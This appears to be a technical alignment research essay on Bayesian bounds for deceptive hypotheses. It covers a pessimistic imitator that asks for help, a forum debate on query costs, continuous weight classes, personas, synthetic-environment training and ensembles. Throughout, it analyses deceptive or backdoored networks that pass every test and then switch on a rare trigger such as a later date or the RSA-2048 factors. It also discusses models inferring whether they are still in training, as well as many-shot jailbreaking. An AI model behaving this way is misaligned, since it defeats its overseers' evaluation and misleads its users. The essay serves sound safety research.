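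Averaging matters because it limits a deceptive hypothesis's influence to its posterior weight. If a system instead commits to one hypothesis, that hypothesis alone determines its predictions, even if its probability was small.

Updating requires a continuing stream of data that shows what happened in the cases where the hypotheses disagreed. Suppose a deceptive hypothesis predicts that a faulty valve is safe. The hypothesis loses weight if engineers inspect the valve, but if nobody checks, it keeps its weight and can mislead the system about the next valve as well. A false prediction could also cause an accident that ends the flow of reliable data.

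Realizability means that the truth is among the hypotheses. Without it, the derivation still limits how much more the mixture loses than its best hypothesis, but that hypothesis's own errors add to the total. A deceptive hypothesis can then gain weight relative to the honest ones. Suppose the best honest hypothesis is only an approximation and loses 0.001 more per round than a deceptive one that matches the truth exactly until it switches to false predictions. After 10,000 rounds, the difference is 10, which shifts the odds towards the deceptive hypothesis by a factor of about 22,000. After the switch, the mixture will follow the deceptive hypothesis until its new losses cancel this advantage.

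The fourth requirement is a matter of degree. If the truth takes K bits to describe and the prior halves with each extra bit, the limit is about 0.69 × K, which is 69 for a 100-bit description and 690 billion for a trillion-bit one. Past data can shrink the limit, because the derivation can start at any moment, using the truth's posterior weight at that moment instead of w. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives an example in which the bound on all errors is a million, while the bound on errors after the first observation is a small constant.

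Past data can't separate the truth from deceptive hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far. If these hypotheses together have a thousand times the truth's prior weight, the truth's posterior can't rise above 1/1,001 until some of them predict wrongly. The ratio of deceptive to true prior weight therefore matters most after long training. The bound on the mixture's expected errors grows only with the logarithm of this ratio, so a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ still allows at most about 69 expected errors when outcomes are certain.

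### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

One way to avoid even a single serious error is to ask for help whenever a plausible hypothesis implies that an action would be a mistake. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitator that does this, adapting the idea from a pessimistic reinforcement learner that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020. The imitator learns to act like a person, the *demonstrator*, in a world that never resets after a mistake.

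The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight. The model in position n belongs to the leading set if

weight of model n ≥ α × (total weight of models 1 to n)

where α is a small number that the designers choose. The rule for acting and asking is the one already described for the pessimistic imitator:

P(imitator takes action a) = minimum over leading models of P(a | model, history)

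P(imitator asks) = 1 − Σ P(imitator takes action a)

Suppose four models have posterior weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The first three qualify, but the fourth would need a weight of 0.05. If those three give "left" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and "right" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the imitator goes left with probability 0.7, goes right with probability 0.1, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.2.

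If the true model is in the leading set, the probability that the imitator takes an action on its own is never higher than the demonstrator's probability of taking it. A deceptive model can cause the imitator to ask the demonstrator, but it can't make the imitator take an action that has zero probability under the true model. An action's total probability can still rise slightly, because the demonstrator may also choose it when asked. If the first model is the true one, the total probability of "right" is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12, compared with 0.10 if the demonstrator had acted alone.

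Under the main theorem, an event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout is also unlikely with the imitator in control, as long as the true model stays in the leading set. The probability that the true model ever leaves the set is at most α/w, so α should be far below w. The theorem also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A companion result limits the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking the demonstrator. The chance of asking must therefore fall towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking.

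The numerical guarantee is very weak. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, an event's probability under the demonstrator must be below about 10⁻³⁴⁵⁰ before the theorem limits its probability under the imitator, even over one step. Yet the simple argument about the leading set shows that no action's probability can more than double in a single step. Much of the weakness must therefore come from the proof, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suspect that better results are possible. They name two limitations that are more basic: the models must include the true one, and choosing α requires an estimate of w.

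In a toy test of the imitator, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients by deciding on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client leaves after a clear run of recommendations that don't fit. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

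A client needs a restaurant in only three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked in about 4% of the cases where there was something to decide. The theory doesn't predict this small share. With the α used in the test, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubed probabilities is above 10⁴⁴. The test is also easier than the problem that deceptive models pose. All its models have fixed probabilities, so evidence against each wrong model that matters accumulates steadily, and none behaves well for a long time and then switches.

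### The cost of asking

In the example with 100 hypotheses, a small α puts every surviving hypothesis in the leading set. In each of the first 99 rounds, one of them disagrees with the rest, so the imitator makes 99 queries and no errors. The mixture makes no queries and about four errors on average. The number of queries needed to avoid those errors grows with 1/w rather than log(1/w).

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem on the AI Alignment Forum, where Cohen had announced the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). Christiano imagined N hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each lead to catastrophe. In each decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. That hypothesis is usually wrong, but in one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, it is correct and all the others recommend the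 same catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell these cases apart, so it has to ask every time. Christiano thought the prior weight of the correct hypothesis was probably below 2^(-100 trillion), which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

Cohen agreed about the worst case but thought it unrealistic, because most wrong hypotheses would fail early and in large groups. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of them would have predicted something else. The number of questions would then grow only with log(1/w) until only hypotheses that predict well remained. After that, Cohen expected the number to depend on the ratio of the deceptive hypotheses' weight to the true hypothesis's weight. Many deceptive hypotheses might also fail at the same especially valuable moments, so one question would expose all of them.

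Christiano doubted that deceptive hypotheses would cluster in this way. A false prediction achieves nothing if the imitator asks at that moment, so a well-timed hypothesis would avoid moments when many others also make false predictions. Cohen answered that spreading out helps deceptive hypotheses as a group, but no single hypothesis has an incentive to do it. Neither argument is a proof, and the theorem doesn't use any assumption about timing.

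Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied to Christiano's objection with a different rule for asking, given in full in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The rule assumes two possible actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that predict with certainty. The designers must know a lower limit w on the true hypothesis's prior weight and an upper limit v on the total prior weight of all deceptive hypotheses. They discard any hypothesis with a weight below w. In each round, the system adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. It acts without asking if all surviving hypotheses predict the same action or if one total exceeds the other by more than v, and otherwise it asks.

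A lead of more than v is safe because the same side would still be ahead if all the deceptive hypotheses disappeared. When the system does ask, the two sides are nearly equal as long as much more than v of the total weight survives, so each answer removes about half of what is left. This can happen only about log₂(1/v) times. From then on, each question removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least w, which allows roughly v/w more. The total is therefore about

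log₂(1/v) + v/w

If w is one in a million and v is one in 100,000, this comes to about 17 + 10 = 27 questions, compared with up to a million in Christiano's worst case. In the example with 100 hypotheses, v is 0.99 and w is 0.01, so the rule doesn't reduce the number of questions, and the system still asks 99.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for a Bayesian predictor and a demonstrator who acts predictably. For a demonstrator who acts partly at random, he expected something like (v/w)² questions, because deceptive hypotheses could then make many small shifts in probability. The rule also assumes that a predictor without deceptive hypotheses is safe and that asking questions never does harm. Christiano questioned the second assumption, since many systems might stop and wait for people at the same time.

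The main disagreement was about the size of v/w. Cohen's best guess was that the true model is simpler than the deceptive models, because a deceptive model has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano pointed out that a short program can generate a longer one and run it, so a deceptive model might find the truth by reasoning that takes fewer bits to describe than the truth itself. If models contain a trillion bits, a difference of 100 bits in the deceptive model's favour would be unsurprising, and v/w would then be about 2¹⁰⁰. Under Kosoy's rule, the problem is manageable if this ratio is small, but nobody in the exchange had a way to measure it.

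### When the weights are continuous

The derivation so far assumes that each hypothesis has a positive prior weight. With continuous quantities, such as a coin's bias or the idealised weights of a neural network, no single value has positive prior weight. For example, under a uniform prior, the probability that a coin's bias is exactly 0.8 is zero. Mixture dominance then guarantees only that M(x) is at least zero, and ln(1/w) is infinite.

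*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the standard repair, which replaces the single true value with a small neighbourhood around it. The neighbourhood has a positive prior probability, and its members predict almost as well as the truth. If each of them loses at most ε more per round, then after n rounds

excess loss ≤ ln(1/prior probability of the neighbourhood) + n × ε

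A smaller neighbourhood lowers the second term but raises the first. As the data grow, the bound is tightest when the neighbourhood shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. In singular learning theory, the neighbourhood's volume is about ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. With ε = 1/n, the bound becomes λ × ln n plus a constant.

For a smooth class with d independent parameters, λ is d/2. The theorem in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* puts the limit at

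ln(1/w) + (d/2) × ln(n/2π) + a term for the curvature at the truth

where w is now the prior's density at the true parameters, and the remaining error vanishes as n grows. One way to understand the new term is as the cost of precision. After n observations, the data can fix each parameter to about ½ × log₂ n binary digits, which is about ten digits for a million observations. For a fair coin and a uniform prior, the expected excess loss is about 1.6 after 100 flips and 3.9 after 10,000.

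*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* concludes that continuous classes do little harm to Bayesian prediction. That is right about average error, since (ln n)/n goes to zero, but it is less reassuring about deception, because the total is no longer finite. For a model with a billion independent parameters and a trillion observations, the new term is about 14 billion, which is a negligible 0.014 per observation if spread evenly. But the same total would allow about 20 billion rounds in which the mixture gives the truth a probability of only 1/2.

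Real networks have many equivalent settings of their weights, so λ can be far below d/2. Their weights also have finite precision, which in principle restores a constant limit. But with a billion 16-bit weights and a uniform prior, that constant is about 11 billion for any single setting, and it is smaller only if many settings make the same predictions.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derived a version of the bound for neural networks that uses neighbourhoods directly. Choose any setting of the weights as a reference. Let C be the number of bits needed to pick out, from the whole prior, the settings whose log-probabilities match the reference to within ε on every possible input. Measured in bits, the mixture's total loss over N examples is then at most

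C + N × ε + the reference's own total loss

If C is 1,000 bits and ε is 0.001, the excess over 100,000 examples is at most 1,100 bits. The bound holds without realizability because the reference need not be the truth. Any errors the reference makes, however, add to the limit.

The words "every possible input" matter for deceptive hypotheses because the usual learning coefficient counts weights as near-equivalent if their *average* loss on the training distribution is close to the best. A network that gives false answers to one rare kind of question can pass that test, since the question hardly affects the average, but it fails Bushnaq's test, which uses the worst input. Bushnaq's bound therefore still applies when the inputs in use differ from those in training, as long as the weights over networks keep updating on true outcomes. The stricter test makes the neighbourhood smaller and C larger,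 and nobody has established how C behaves in practice or whether it shrinks with ε in the way the learning coefficient describes.

The change from a constant to a term in log n also changes the role of simplicity. In Solomonoff induction, the prior favours short programs, and the length of the true program alone determines the limit. In a continuous class, the prior's density affects only the constant term, so with enough data the learning coefficient matters more. Bushnaq argued in an earlier sketch, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, that a uniform prior over weights could still favour simple programs because far more weight settings would correspond to them. Bushnaq later replaced the sketch, which contained many mistakes. The finished version proves the bound in terms of C but leaves the full correspondence between networks and programs as a conjecture that is probably false for some architectures.

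## Whether the deceptive hypothesis is a source in the context or the network itself

The bound on deceptive hypotheses applies to any mixture, whatever its hypotheses describe. For a language model, the hypotheses could be possible sources of the text in the context or whole networks that training might have returned. Readers ran into this ambiguity as soon as Cohen announced the imitation paper.

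### A misreading in 2021

In the comments on Cohen's announcement, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger objected that the paper assumed away *inner alignment*, the problem it claimed to solve. Inner alignment means making sure that a model found by training pursues the aim it was trained for. Hubinger took the Bayesian imitator to be the trained model, and argued that nobody can guarantee that a trained neural network is a perfect Bayesian.

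Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that the Bayesian updating was the process that selects models. Any of those models might be deceptive, and the algorithm limits the chance that a deceptive one succeeds. Shah still thought that the paper mostly left out what makes inner alignment hard in practice. Hubinger admitted to having misunderstood the setup and added a note withdrawing the original comment. Later in the thread, Hubinger distinguished two readings, in which the Bayesian learner could represent either what we want a trained model to do or how we want the training process to work.

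The mistake was easy to make because the imitator has one unbroken history. Cohen and colleagues designed it never to reset or stop learning, so reading the history and selecting a model are the same process. In an ordinary language model they are separate, so anyone applying the bound has to decide which one counts as the updating.

### Deceptive authors within one context

In the in-context sense, the hypotheses are latent tasks. Suppose the text so far could come from a careful author or from one who is accurate up to a certain point and then lies. Let w be the prior weight on the careful author. If the careful author wrote the text, the total log loss of a network that averages over authors is at most ln(1/w) higher than that of a predictor given the author in advance. This bound is 0.105 nats when w is 0.9 and 4.6 nats when w is 0.01.

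This guarantee is about identifying the source of the text, so it doesn't make the predictions true. If a deceptive author wrote the text, that author is the source, and a good mixture will learn to predict the lies. In the persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, three of the five personas were harmful (psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic). The researchers connect their results with many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of behaviour that developers tried to train away. This is consistent with the bound, because an accurate reader of such a prompt would also expect the next answer to be in character.

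### The allowance starts again in every context

The weights are fixed during use, so whatever posterior the network reaches in one context has no effect on the next. The limit of ln(1/w) therefore applies to each context separately, and over m contexts

total excess loss ≤ m × ln(1/w)

The total can be this large. Suppose the honest author has a weight of 0.9 and the deceptive one has 0.1, and they differ only in their answer to one question, which comes up once in every conversation. The honest author is the true source every time. The network gives the lie a probability of 0.1 in each conversation, so sampling its answers in a million conversations would produce about 100,000 lies. A mixture that carried its posterior from one conversation to the next would rule out the deceptive author after seeing the true answer once, so its expected number of lies over the million conversations is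 0.1.

If one in ten training conversations came from the deceptive author, 0.1 is the right prediction for the training text. The loss arises because the model is used on conversations from a different mix of sources. Developers can correct this by training further on honest conversations, but then training removes the deceptive author, so the guarantee has to come from a theory of training.

### Text that the model wrote itself

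In a conversation, the model generates much of the context itself, which weakens the guarantee even within one context. The bound limits only how much more the mixture loses than the true source does on the same text. If the true source generated the text, no predictor has a lower expected loss than the source itself. But if the model generated it, the true source might assign it a tiny probability or none at all, and the mixture's loss can then be arbitrarily large without violating the bound.

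Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.9 to the honest author, who gets 1% of sentences wrong, and 0.1 to the deceptive author, who has reached the point where every sentence is false. The next sentence is false with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109. If the model samples a false one and then treats it as evidence, the deceptive author's weight rises to 0.1/0.109, or 0.92, and the sentence after that will also be false with probability 0.92. The weight rises because of the model's own random choice, although nothing about the source has changed.

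Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one of which contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. As a passive predictor, the model works well: it gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly expects the prize. But if the model chooses a box itself, by sampling from the same probabilities, and then updates on the choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain of finding the prize whichever box it chose. The right probability is still 1/2. The two ways of updating are

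choice treated as evidence: P(task | choice, outcome) ∝ P(task) × P(choice | task) × P(outcome | task, choice)

choice treated as the model's own: P(task | choice, outcome) ∝ P(task) × P(outcome | task, choice)

The second formula drops the factor for the choice, so the model learns only from what happens afterwards. The imitator in the 2021 discussion follows the same principle, because its posterior counts only actions that the demonstrator chose. Training on ordinary text does not give a language model this rule. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised training can teach a model to distinguish its own actions from observations if the two have different error signals.

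Experiments suggest this happens in practice. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that on long tasks, a model's accuracy at turn 100 fell further when researchers put more errors into the record of its earlier turns. Larger models were affected too. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. Errors in the new attempts were structurally similar to those in the old ones, and telling the models about the failures didn't remove the effect. A mixture that took the errors as evidence of a careless author would behave this way, but so would a network that simply copies patterns from its context. In either case, a model's own output can move it away from the source its developers intended.

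### A network that passes every coin test

In the training sense, each hypothesis is a whole network, and a deceptive one may perform in-context inference perfectly whenever anyone checks. The coin example from earlier sections can be extended to show this. Suppose every training sequence starts with a letter from A to Y, followed by flips of a coin whose bias comes from a uniform prior. The letter Z never appears. One network that training could return predicts heads with probability

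(heads + 1)/(flips + 2) after any letter from A to Y

(tails + 1)/(flips + 2) after Z

This is the exact posterior predictive on every prompt that occurs in training, so the network reaches the lowest possible expected loss. It would also pass the tests used for the in-context sense, as long as the prompts came from the same 25 letters. Its continuations would reveal the right posterior, the order of the flips would make no difference, and its predictions would have the martingale property.

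After Z and eight heads in ten flips, the network gives heads a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.75. With a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the correct formula has an expected excess loss of about 3 over 1,000 flips, while the network's is about 830 and keeps growing by 0.83 per flip. One could still call the network Bayesian by saying that its prior gives ordinary coins no weight after Z, but then w is zero and ln(1/w) is infinite, so the bound allows any amount of loss.

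The letter Z stands for anything that occurs in use but not in training or testing, such as a later date. This network has no purpose, but a deceptive one could switch at the same point to bring about some result, and its record up to then would look just as good.

Suppose a mixture gives a weight of 1/2 each to this network and an honest one that uses the correct formula after every letter. Training on A to Y leaves the odds unchanged. But if the mixture keeps updating those odds during use, its total excess loss over the honest network is at most ln 2, or 0.69, across all prompts that start with Z. The limit doesn't restart with each context, because the mixture is learning which network to trust. This protection, which the imitation paper describes, disappears if training returns only the deceptive network.

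A trained network only approximates the ideal predictor, which leaves even more room for such behaviour. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose expected loss over a whole sequence is within η bits of the mixture's. They prove that its extra squared error, averaged over tasks by prior weight, is at most about 0.69η. But for a single task of prior weight w, the extra error can be of order η/w.

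Their construction resembles the network with the letter Z. It takes an opening passage to which the mixture gives a probability of one in a billion, and replaces the predictions that follow it with uniform noise. Each replaced prediction adds at most a billionth of a bit to the expected loss, so a predictor within 0.001 bits of the ideal could produce noise for a million steps after that passage. Confident false predictions add more loss. If each gives the true symbol a probability of 0.001, the predictor could make about 100,000 of them within the same limit. A training loss very close to the minimum is therefore strong evidence about how a predictor behaves on typical prompts, but almost no evidence about how it behaves on a prompt this rare.

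### Personas and the network behind them

In an AI assistant, the deceptive hypothesis could be either a source in the context or the network itself. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and that later training mostly refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper leaves open whether all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from such characters.

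On the operating system view, the network only simulates a character, and any goals belong to that character. A deceptive hypothesis is then a latent task, which could be a character who lies or a story in which a helpful assistant later becomes corrupt without having planned to. On the "masked shoggoth" view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to achieve them. The deceptive hypothesis is then the network itself, and a perfect understanding of the character wouldn't predict when the network will drop the role. On an intermediate view, a simple mechanism switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged, although no character has that aim. This mechanism would also lie outside the mixture over characters.

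Marks and colleagues think that reusing simulated characters is a simple way for a network to fit the data in later training, which is a reason to expect the operating system view to be roughly right. But networks trained from scratch to play chess and Go learned goal-directed behaviour without any characters to reuse. The argument from reuse weakens as a model learns more after pretraining.

Some behaviour clearly fits the character account. Training a model to insert security flaws into code can lead it to say, in unrelated conversations, that it wants to harm people. The effect largely disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because the same code no longer suggests a malicious author. In the bound's terms, fine-tuning changed the prior weights of the latent tasks. The strongest version of this idea treats all fine-tuning as Bayesian conditioning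 on the training examples, which Marks and colleagues consider too strong a claim for the evidence.

### Kosoy's synthetic environments

Hubinger pointed out that the imitator relies on comparing many models, whereas deep learning produces one network, possibly something like the maximum a posteriori (MAP) choice. In response, Kosoy proposed training a single network to recognise disagreement between hypotheses within its context and to abstain when it does.

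The network would learn by *meta-learning*, which means training on many different environments so that it learns how to learn a new one. The environments would be entirely synthetic. Designers could generate them with short programs that have limited running time, or perhaps with randomly weighted networks. Since they made the environments, they would know the true probability q of every outcome and could compare it with the network's prediction p. As given in the thread under michaelcohen's post, the reward is

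reward for predicting = 1 − (1 − δ) × the largest value of (p + ε)/(q + ε) over all outcomes

reward for asking = 0

where δ and ε are numbers between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.5. Certainty about an outcome that is in fact impossible earns 1 − 0.5 × 1.01/0.01, or −49.5. A network that would otherwise make a prediction with certainty should ask instead unless its chance of being wrong is below 1%. Kosoy thought that this exact formula was probably not quite right but that something like it might work.

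This design follows the first of Hubinger's two readings, in that training produces a network whose in-context inference includes the safety rule. Hubinger objected that high reward in training doesn't guarantee that the network is aiming at that reward, since a deceptive network would also earn it, then stop cooperating later. Kosoy replied that designers can compare the network's performance with the theoretical optimum. If they also run it in n synthetic environments, each for as long as they intend to use it, they can reduce the probability of failure in use to about 1/n.

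Hubinger answered that this works for a network that fails at random but not for one that waits for a specific signal. The standard example of such a signal is the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A network could behave well until it reads the factors, and the trainers can't test it by showing it the factors. Any useful system would also read real text, from which it could work out the date and whether it was still in training.

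Kosoy replied that the network would never see real text in training. If the real world is another draw from the prior that generated the synthetic environments, nothing distinguishes it as real. Hubinger doubted that such a network could compete with models trained on real data. Kosoy argued that if a search is powerful enough to find a network that deliberately makes false predictions, that network's computation must somewhere contain the knowledge that they are false. A network that used the same knowledge to abstain should then be about as easy to find. Hubinger disagreed, because the weights might contain only a general ability to plan towards some simple goal, and the network would work out the deception anew each time. A deceptive network could have almost any goal, whereas a network that behaves well for the right reasons needs the right goal, which may be more complex. Kosoy answered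 that the reward in this proposal isn't complex.

Kosoy argued that the weak point was realizability, which the imitation paper also assumes, rather than the difference between deep learning and Bayesian inference. Hubinger had first thought realizability irrelevant, since a deceptive network could have a higher prior weight than the true model even if the assumption held. Kosoy explained that, in this setting, realizability lets us treat the real environment as if it were sampled from the prior. Hubinger then agreed that realizability was the difficulty, but seriously questioned whether it would hold in practice.

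Kosoy's last step works much better for an exact Bayesian than for a trained network. Suppose the real world has a prior weight of one in 10³⁰. Realizability still holds, and the low weight adds at most ln(10³⁰), or about 69, to an exact mixture's total log loss. But a training run of a billion synthetic environments has only about one chance in 10²¹ of including the real world. A network that fails only in that environment would almost certainly pass every test. Kosoy's limit of 1/n holds on average over environments drawn from the prior, but people will use the network in one particular environment.

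Li and Teng make the same point quantitatively, although for log loss rather than Kosoy's reward. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training, the average extra squared error is at most

0.69 × (√(log₂ C) + √(C × η))²

With C = 1, the allowed extra error is a harmless 0.69 × η. If the network is used only in the world with a prior weight of 10⁻³⁰, C is 10³⁰, and even an η of 0.001 allows an extra error of about 10²⁷. One suggested remedy is to give important tasks a fixed share of the training data, which replaces the tiny prior weight with that share. With a share of 10%, C is only 10. For Kosoy's proposal, this would mean adding real-world data to the synthetic environments. The network could then learn what the real world looks like, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

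Later work makes the synthetic data itself seem more practical than it did in 2021. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trained networks on the output of universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program, and found that this data can teach general prediction strategies. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) shows that pretraining on random data passed through random computations approximates Solomonoff's prior in the limit. Neither result settles Hubinger's doubt about competitiveness, since the leading language models still learn mainly from human text. A predictor trained on log loss also always gives an answer, so the proposal's use of abstention has to be tested separately.

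### Evidence that would tell them apart

If a model makes false predictions in some kind of context, researchers can supply the true outcomes there and track the cumulative loss. If the falsehoods come from a deceptive source in a mixture, the excess loss should level off at or below ln(1/w), where w is the honest source's initial weight. If they come from the network itself, the excess loss may keep growing, as it does after the letter Z. The test has to be long enough to distinguish the two cases, because an honest source with a weight of one in a billion allows an excess loss of 21 nats, or about 30 predictions at even odds. Researchers could calibrate the method on models with each kind of deception planted in them.

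Changing the training text is another way to test the character account. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of malign AI behaviour to pretraining made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding benign descriptions made it behave better. We'd expect this if the behaviour came from latent tasks whose weights depend on the training text. If a deceptive tendency didn't change with the training text or with evidence in the context, that would be evidence that it belongs to the network itself.

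To estimate the risk of deception that nobody has yet observed, researchers need to know how often training produces a network that is right on every familiar prompt but wrong on an unfamiliar one. They could train many small transformers on the coin data without the letter Z and count how many make wrong predictions after a Z. Kosoy's proposal needs a similar experiment, in which researchers use synthetic environments to train a predictor that can abstain, then test it on a family of environments so rare that training almost certainly never included it. If the predictor asks for help there, it has learned a rule that extends beyond its training data, but if it gives confident false answers, good average performance on the prior was not enough to prevent them.

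## Whether training yields an average over networks or a single one

Even if the training sense were exactly true, and training returned each network with its posterior probability, a training run would return only one network with fixed weights. The bound on deceptive hypotheses wouldn't cover that network, which could go on making errors indefinitely, like the frozen draw in the example with 100 hypotheses. The training sense would instead give a probability that the network is deceptive.

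### The posterior share of deceptive networks

Let d be the total prior weight of the deceptive networks that fit the training data. Let h be the total prior weight of the honest ones, which go on predicting truthfully in situations that training didn't cover. While the two groups make the same predictions, they have the same likelihood, and it cancels out of Bayes' rule:

P(training returns a deceptive network) = d / (d + h)

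Suppose deceptive networks fill 0.2% of weight space, honest ones fill 0.8%, and networks that predict badly fill the other 99%. Training rules out the bad predictors. The probability of a deceptive network then rises from 0.2% to 20%, and that of an honest one from 0.8% to 80%. The ratio between them is still one to four, and another trillion tokens of the same kind of text would not change it. Developers have to find data on which the two groups make different predictions to change the ratio, or change the prior, for example by using a different architecture.

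The cancellation is exact only if the predictions are identical. Over ten trillion tokens, even a difference of one trillionth of a nat in average loss would shift the odds by a factor of about 22,000. Either group could have the advantage. A deceptive network uses some of its capacity to plan the deception, but the ability to plan might improve its predictions. Ordinary SGD is probably too noisy for differences this small to matter.

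When the two groups of networks first disagree, the chance of a false answer is 20% for both the average and a single network. Updating on the true outcome then removes the deceptive networks from the average, but a single deceptive network with fixed weights keeps giving false answers, as does every copy of it. If a million people use the same network, there is a 20% chance that all of them get false answers.

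### The most probable network or a random draw

In the thread under michaelcohen's post, Christiano suggested that searching for a neural network is like searching for the MAP hypothesis, and thought that efficient algorithms in general would run one hypothesis most of the time. Hubinger took a similar view of SGD and expected this to remain true. He argued that even with unlimited computing power, developers would prefer a local search because it finds a good network with far less computation than tracking a population of them.

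A MAP search and a posterior draw can give opposite results. Suppose one honest function has a posterior probability of 0.05, and 95 deceptive functions have 0.01 each. A MAP search returns the honest function every time, while a posterior draw returns a deceptive one 95% of the time. With the labels swapped, MAP always returns a deceptive function, and the draw does so only 5% of the time. For small classifiers, the million training runs by Mingard and colleagues are evidence for the posterior draw, since a strict MAP search would have returned the same function in every run. Hubinger also described SGD as returning whichever good network is easiest to find. If ease of finding differs from prior weight, neither calculation gives the right probability of deception.

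Kosoy rejected a sharp division between SGD and Bayesian inference, arguing that any effective learning algorithm approximates Bayesian inference in the sense that it learns from about as few examples as a Bayesian with some rich prior would need. Hubinger agreed that SGD must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but doubted that Bayesian error bounds would follow. Hubinger's doubt seems right, because efficient learning is measured by average accuracy, which a single network can achieve. For example, the network that gives wrong answers after the letter Z still has the lowest possible expected loss on its training data.

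Cohen argued that a predictor as intelligent as a person has to compare several models of the world, so a powerful network would presumably consider every model that a person could think of. Hubinger replied that SGD doesn't need to be able to compare models itself if it can find a network that can. But then the comparison happens inside one network, much like the averaging over strategies that Wurgaft and colleagues describe, and it offers no protection if that network is the deceptive hypothesis.

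### Training several networks

Kosoy suggested that if SGD returns one hypothesis at a time, developers could recover several leading hypotheses by training from different random starts or by adding noise that gradually fades. They could also estimate confidence with a Gaussian process. Random starts help only if SGD isn't a strict MAP search, because a strict search would find the same network each time. A set of networks trained separately from different starts is called a *deep ensemble*, and a system built on one could ask a person for help whenever its members disagree.

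The protection depends on the probability that every member is deceptive. If each run has a 20% chance of returning a deceptive network and the runs are independent, the probability that all five runs do so is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If deceptive networks have a thousand times the posterior weight of honest ones, developers need roughly a thousand runs to expect one honest network. Christiano argued that running enough hypotheses would multiply the compute needed for inference by about this ratio of deceptive to honest weight, which is infeasible at his figure of 2¹⁰⁰.

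Hubinger's main objection was that networks from the same basic training process are probably highly correlated, and become more so as they grow. If training samples networks from a Bayesian posterior, separate runs are independent draws from it. The networks can still be alike if the posterior is concentrated, so that nearly all runs of a recipe produce honest networks or nearly all produce deceptive ones. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the recipe produces deceptive networks 1% of the time, and a 20% chance that it produces them 99% of the time. The probability that a single network is deceptive is then 0.206. The probability that all five networks in an ensemble are deceptive is 0.190, so the four extra training runs barely reduce the risk.

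Another commenter, Vlad Mikulik, worried that the leading models might make the same errors, either because they coordinate or because of how the system approximates the posterior. Cohen agreed that this could happen with neural networks, and claimed to have solved the problem only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

Koen Holtman described a case with 10 billion equally probable models, one of them true. If the threshold α in the imitator's rule is 1/10,000, the leading set contains only 10,000 models, and the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If it is missing, the models in the set could all behave well until the same moment and then deviate in the same way, and the imitator would detect no disagreement. Setting α below one in 10 billion prevents this by keeping every model in the set. An ensemble of five networks is a much smaller sample than Holtman's leading set,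 so it protects against this failure only if honest networks have a substantial share of the posterior.

### How much separate runs disagree

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures disagreement between models by how much pooling their predictions reduces the loss. Suppose two models choose between two words, and one gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their average loss is 1.20. Pooling their predictions, by averaging the log probabilities and rescaling, gives each word 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The disagreement is the difference between the two losses, 0.51. If both models had given the correct word 0.1, the disagreement would be zero even though both were badly wrong.

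Disagreement fell as models grew, both in public families of language models and in small character-level models. Hubinger was therefore right about the direction of the trend, but the decline was slow. The fitted curves imply that a model with ten times as many weights disagrees with its counterparts 17% to 37% less. The error that the models shared fell faster. For one family trained on web text, the fits imply that a tenfold increase in size removes about 42% of the shared error and 31% of the disagreement. Disagreement therefore makes up a growing share of the remaining avoidable error as models grow, though the size of this share depends on an uncertain estimate of how unpredictable text is.

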